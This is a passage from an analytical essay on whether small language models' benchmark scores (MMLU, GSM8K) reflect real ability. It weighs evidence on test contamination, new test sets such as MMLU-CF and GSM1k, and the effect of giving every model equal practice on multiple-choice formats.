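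Benjamin and Lawrence independently checked an earlier version of the study and found serious flaws. Li's code had raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting these problems greatly reduced Li's estimates of the size of closed models such as GPT-5.5. But the finding about release dates held in every check they tried, including comparisons within the same company and model family. They disagreed with Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, because the law was not meant to cover factual recall. That seems right, since none of the five tests behind the law is purely about facts.

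The revised study mostly tests obscure facts, so its result may not hold for the textbook knowledge in MMLU. It also counts refusals as failures, which penalises cautious models, and newer models from some companies refuse more often. Its confidence interval does not rule out a gain of up to four points a year, though that is still below the 15 or so that the densing law would predict.

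## Checking whether the score reflects ability

Newer small models have improved at MMLU faster than at recalling obscure facts. Some of the difference may be real progress in the textbook knowledge and reasoning that MMLU tests. But a score can also rise without a matching rise in ability. This can happen when:

- the training data contains the test questions themselves;
- the training data contains the same questions in different words;
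- the developer trains the model on similar material, such as other multiple-choice exams, without using any of the test's own questions.

Exact and reworded copies of test questions are both contamination, but practice on similar material is not. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call such practice "training on the test task" and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Some developers mix sample instructions and answers into a model's main training, or rewrite ordinary training text as questions and answers. Others try several mixtures of training data and keep the one that gives the best test scores, as Meta did for Llama 3.

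### Looking for contamination

The surest check is to search the training data for the test questions. Developers often do this before training and delete any text that shares long runs of words with a test. This search can miss reworded questions, which share few such runs. That matters for Phi-3-mini because other language models generated part of its training text, and a model trained on MMLU questions could reproduce them in different words.

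Outsiders can rarely search the training data. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2024) reports that none of the top ten models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had a disclosed training set. It also reviews 50 papers on detecting contamination, most of which rely on indirect signs.

One sign that a model has seen a text is that it finds the text more predictable than unseen text, but simple or commonplace text is predictable too. Another sign is that the model can recite the rest of a passage when given the start. *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that some models, given only an MMLU question, reproduced its answer options word for word, which is strong evidence of exposure. A failure to recite proves much less, because a model usually has to see a text many times to memorise it, and large models memorise better than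 small ones. If a model as small as Phi-3-mini failed to recite the test, that would therefore be weak evidence that it had never seen it.

Fu and colleagues tested three of the assumptions behind these methods on text that models had seen in training. The methods did little better than random guessing. Some can also appear to work for the wrong reason. For example, if all the "seen" texts are older than the "unseen" ones, a method may be detecting the age of the texts.

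Stanford HAI discusses contamination in the same chapter as the 142-fold figure. It also cites BetterBench, a review of 24 well-known tests, which rated MMLU poorly on quality and found that 17 of the tests lacked scripts for reproducing their results. Elsewhere in the chapter, Stanford HAI mentions complaints that some MMLU questions are wrong or too simple, and warns that developers sometimes use unusual prompts that raise their scores. Google's reported MMLU score for Gemini Ultra, for instance, relied on the model writing out its reasoning, which other developers' models had not done. Stanford HAI advises readers to interpret MMLU results "with caution", but doesn't repeat the advice beside the 142-fold figure.

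### A new set of questions

Since detection is unreliable, a better approach is to give the models questions they are unlikely to have seen. Zhao and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, built MMLU-CF ("contamination-free") for this purpose:

1. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from over 200 billion public web documents, and cleaned the set down to 1.66 million.
2. They had GPT-4o rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 9, and sampled 50,000 questions centred on level 6. Nearly a third of MMLU's own questions are below level 4.
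3. They had GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude check the questions for errors and harmful content, and kept those with an average rating above 4 out of 5.
4. They reworded each question and shuffled its options. In about half the questions, they also replaced one option with "None of the other choices".

This left 20,000 questions in 14 fields, half of them public and half secret. If a model starts to do much better on the public half than on the secret half, its developer has probably trained it on the public questions, deliberately or not.

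"Contamination-free" is too strong a name. Zhao and colleagues reworded questions from public websites, mostly exam sites, so a model may well have seen some of the originals. But the test removes any advantage from memorising MMLU itself.

The table shows 5-shot scores on MMLU and on the secret half of MMLU-CF. All six models are chat or instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | MMLU (%) | MMLU-CF (%) | Drop (points) |
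|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | not published | 88.0 | 73.4 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | not published | 71.4 | 58.2 | 13.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 | 70.9 | 57.9 | 13.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 | 68.9 | 52.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 68.4 | 57.3 | 11.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 60.3 | 50.7 | 9.6 |

Phi-3-mini lost 13 points, but so did nearly every other model, because MMLU-CF is a harder test. Zhao and colleagues measured how much each kind of rewriting contributed. GPT-4o scored 79.8% on the new questions before any changes, 77.9% after rewording and shuffling, and 73.4% once "None of the other choices" was among the options. Most of its drop from 88.0% therefore came from the choice of questions and from the extra option, which makes a question harder even for a model that has never seen it. Rewording and shuffling, which should hurt only a model relying on memory, lowered the scores of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5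 and Llama 3.1 8B by about two points each.

Other models with MMLU scores between 68% and 73% lost 11 to 18 points, and Phi-3-mini's loss was near the middle of that range. It is still just behind GPT-3.5 and well ahead of Mistral 7B. If leaked questions had inflated its MMLU score more than the other models' scores, it should have fallen further than they did. The comparison doesn't rule out contamination that affected all the models about equally.

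Zhao and colleagues did not test Chinchilla, but Llama 2 70B is a useful stand-in because it has the same number of parameters and a similar MMLU score. On MMLU-CF, Qwen2.5-3B beats Llama 2 70B by 55.9% to 52.2%, although it is 23 times smaller. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is 45 times smaller, scores 51.2%, and with 10,000 questions, a one-point gap could be due to chance. So small models match Llama 2 70B at least as well on fresh questions as they do on MMLU.

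Some of Llama 2's 16.7-point drop may be due to tuning, because its MMLU score in the table is the one Meta published for the base model, while its MMLU-CF score is for the chat version. Tuning could also make the chat version easier for Qwen to beat.

Microsoft has an interest in the result, since it made both Phi-3 and MMLU-CF and holds the secret questions. Phi-3-mini is unlikely to have trained on the finished test, because the model came out before GPT-4o, which was used to build the test. There could still be a subtler bias, because the test favours questions that other language models rated as clear and correct, and these may suit a model trained partly on text written by language models.

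### A new set of arithmetic problems

The contamination study that Stanford HAI cites is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024). They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, and Microsoft was not involved. For the study, they created a new equivalent of GSM8K, the school mathematics test on which Phi-3-mini did so well.

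The new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems. Paid annotators wrote them without help from language models, using three GSM8K problems at a time as a guide to style and difficulty. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem where the two answers differed. They also matched GSM1k to GSM8K on the number of steps per problem and the size of the answers.

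GSM1k seems to match GSM8K closely, so harder problems wouldn't explain a model's lower score on GSM1k. When Zhang and colleagues showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, participants picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems, compared with 4.1 from GSM8K.

Some models did worse, by up to 8 points. Zhang and colleagues found that Phi and Mistral models of almost every size lost points, while the leading models of the time lost few or none. Phi-2, the predecessor of Phi-3-mini, dropped 6 points. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, one for shorter texts (4k) and one for longer texts (128k), each with two prompts.

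| Version and prompt | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k, standard prompt | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 |
| 128k, standard prompt | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 |
| 4k, alternative prompt | 80.7 | 80.0 | 0.7 |
| 128k, alternative prompt | 81.8 | 78.3 | 3.5 |

The average drop is a little over 2 points. The standard error of each difference is about 1.6 points, so the drops of 4.0 and 3.5 points are probably not due to chance, but the other two could be. Which version has the larger drop depends on the prompt. This suggests that the exact figures don't mean much.

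These losses are small compared with the scores that remain. Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, while Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters, solved 54%. Phi-3-mini solved about 75% with the standard prompt, the same as GPT-3.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the most overfitted models, those whose scores depend most on the particular test, can reason about new problems.

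GSM1k doesn't measure performance on MMLU, so applying its score drops to MMLU gives only a rough guide. Subtracting 4 points from Phi-3-mini's original MMLU score of 68.8% leaves 64.8%. Subtracting 8 points, the largest drop for any model on GSM1k, leaves 60.8%, which is still above Stanford HAI's 60% threshold.

Leaked questions explain only part of the GSM1k results. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was weak (0.36). One of the most overfitted models showed no sign of having memorised the test. The Llemma models' scores hardly dropped, even though their public training data includes a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to the test, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it.

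### Giving every model the same practice

MMLU-CF uses new questions but keeps MMLU's four lettered options, so a model that has practised on multiple-choice exams has the same advantage on both.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues dealt with this by giving every model the same practice before the test. They took 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. They then fitted this formula to the models' scores:

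accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is training compute, c is the point at which models begin to beat chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. On MMLU, the lead was 7.3 percentage points.

Next, the researchers trained all 56 models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. The newer models' lead over the older ones fell to 0.5 points, which is not statistically significant. On GSM8K, similar training with mathematics problems cut the lead from 19.1 points to 0.5. Older models gained far more, and some that had scored at chance level improved by at least ten points. Newer models gained little, presumably because they had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

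As a check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to create the lead artificially by giving practice to copies of the older models and comparing them with the originals. The practised copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU, but this lead almost vanished once both groups had further practice.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested whether contamination could explain the newer models' lead, using two other four-option tests, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense). Testers normally run these in "cloze" form, where the model gives a probability for the text of each possible answer without being shown the list of options, and the most probable answer counts as its choice. In this form, newer and older models scored within about a point of each other. When they rewrote the same questions in MMLU's style, with all four options listed and a letter to choose, the newer models led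 by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag.

The questions and answers were identical in both versions, so the newer models can't simply have known more of the answers. They were better at choosing a letter, which older and smaller models often struggle to do. Small models especially tend to pick A. The reverse experiment gave the same result. With MMLU in cloze form, the newer models' lead shrank from 6.8 points to 0.8.

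The 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored no better than chance on MMLU, but that score may understate its ability, which changes how to read its comparison with Phi-3-mini. Before practice, the older models in the study began to beat chance at about the size of Pythia 6.9B, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to beat chance at about the size of Pythia 410M, which is 17 times smaller.

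The result depends on the practice material. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) points out that the practice set supplied with MMLU is mostly reading comprehension, while MMLU tests knowledge. It also reports that one model's score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the practice set.

Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first practises on that question to learn the format. It then answers each of the test's other questions many times, and training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common answer, without showing it the correct one. Training on the test questions could still give an unfair advantage, so Wang and Heckel repeated the process using only half of a test. The models did almost as well on the other half.

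Wang and Heckel applied the method to mathematics models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math. Versions that developers had tuned for reasoning began an average of 27 points ahead of the 7-billion-parameter base model, and nearly all of that lead disappeared. But one model, trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead. Phi-3-mini also learned from text written by larger models, so it may keep some of its advantage too, although they did not test it.

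### What equal practice does to the size ratio

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models at equal training compute, whereas Stanford HAI compares sizes, so the correction affects the two comparisons differently. Much of the fall in size came from training on more text per parameter rather than from practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which used similar compute and is almost nine times larger. They describe this as a real benefit.

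The saving in compute is more doubtful. Phi-3-mini matched Chinchilla's score with an eighth of the training compute, but it dates from the period when developers were giving their models more practice. Suppose that practice would raise Chinchilla's score by 7 points and Phi-3-mini's not at all. At the Llama 2 models' rate of 5.8 points per doubling in size, 7 points correspond to a 2.3-fold difference in size. A model of Chinchilla's type with that practice would then need only about 30 billion parameters to match Phi-3-mini, which would make it 8 times Phi-3-mini's size instead of 18.

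Seven points may be too much for a model as large as Chinchilla. Instruction tuning, which is one form of practice, added only 3.3 to 5.5 points to PaLM and LLaMA models of about that size. Gains of that size would leave a ratio between 9 and 12. But Microsoft's data selection and tuning may have given Phi-3-mini more practice than the average newer model. If its advantage from practice were 14 points, the ratio would be only about 3.5.

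Comparing only tuned models gives higher figures. Phi-3-mini matched the tuned LLaMA-65B, which is 17 times larger, and beat Flan-PaLM-cont, which is 16 times larger. The two larger models may have had less practice than Phi-3-mini, but both had some.
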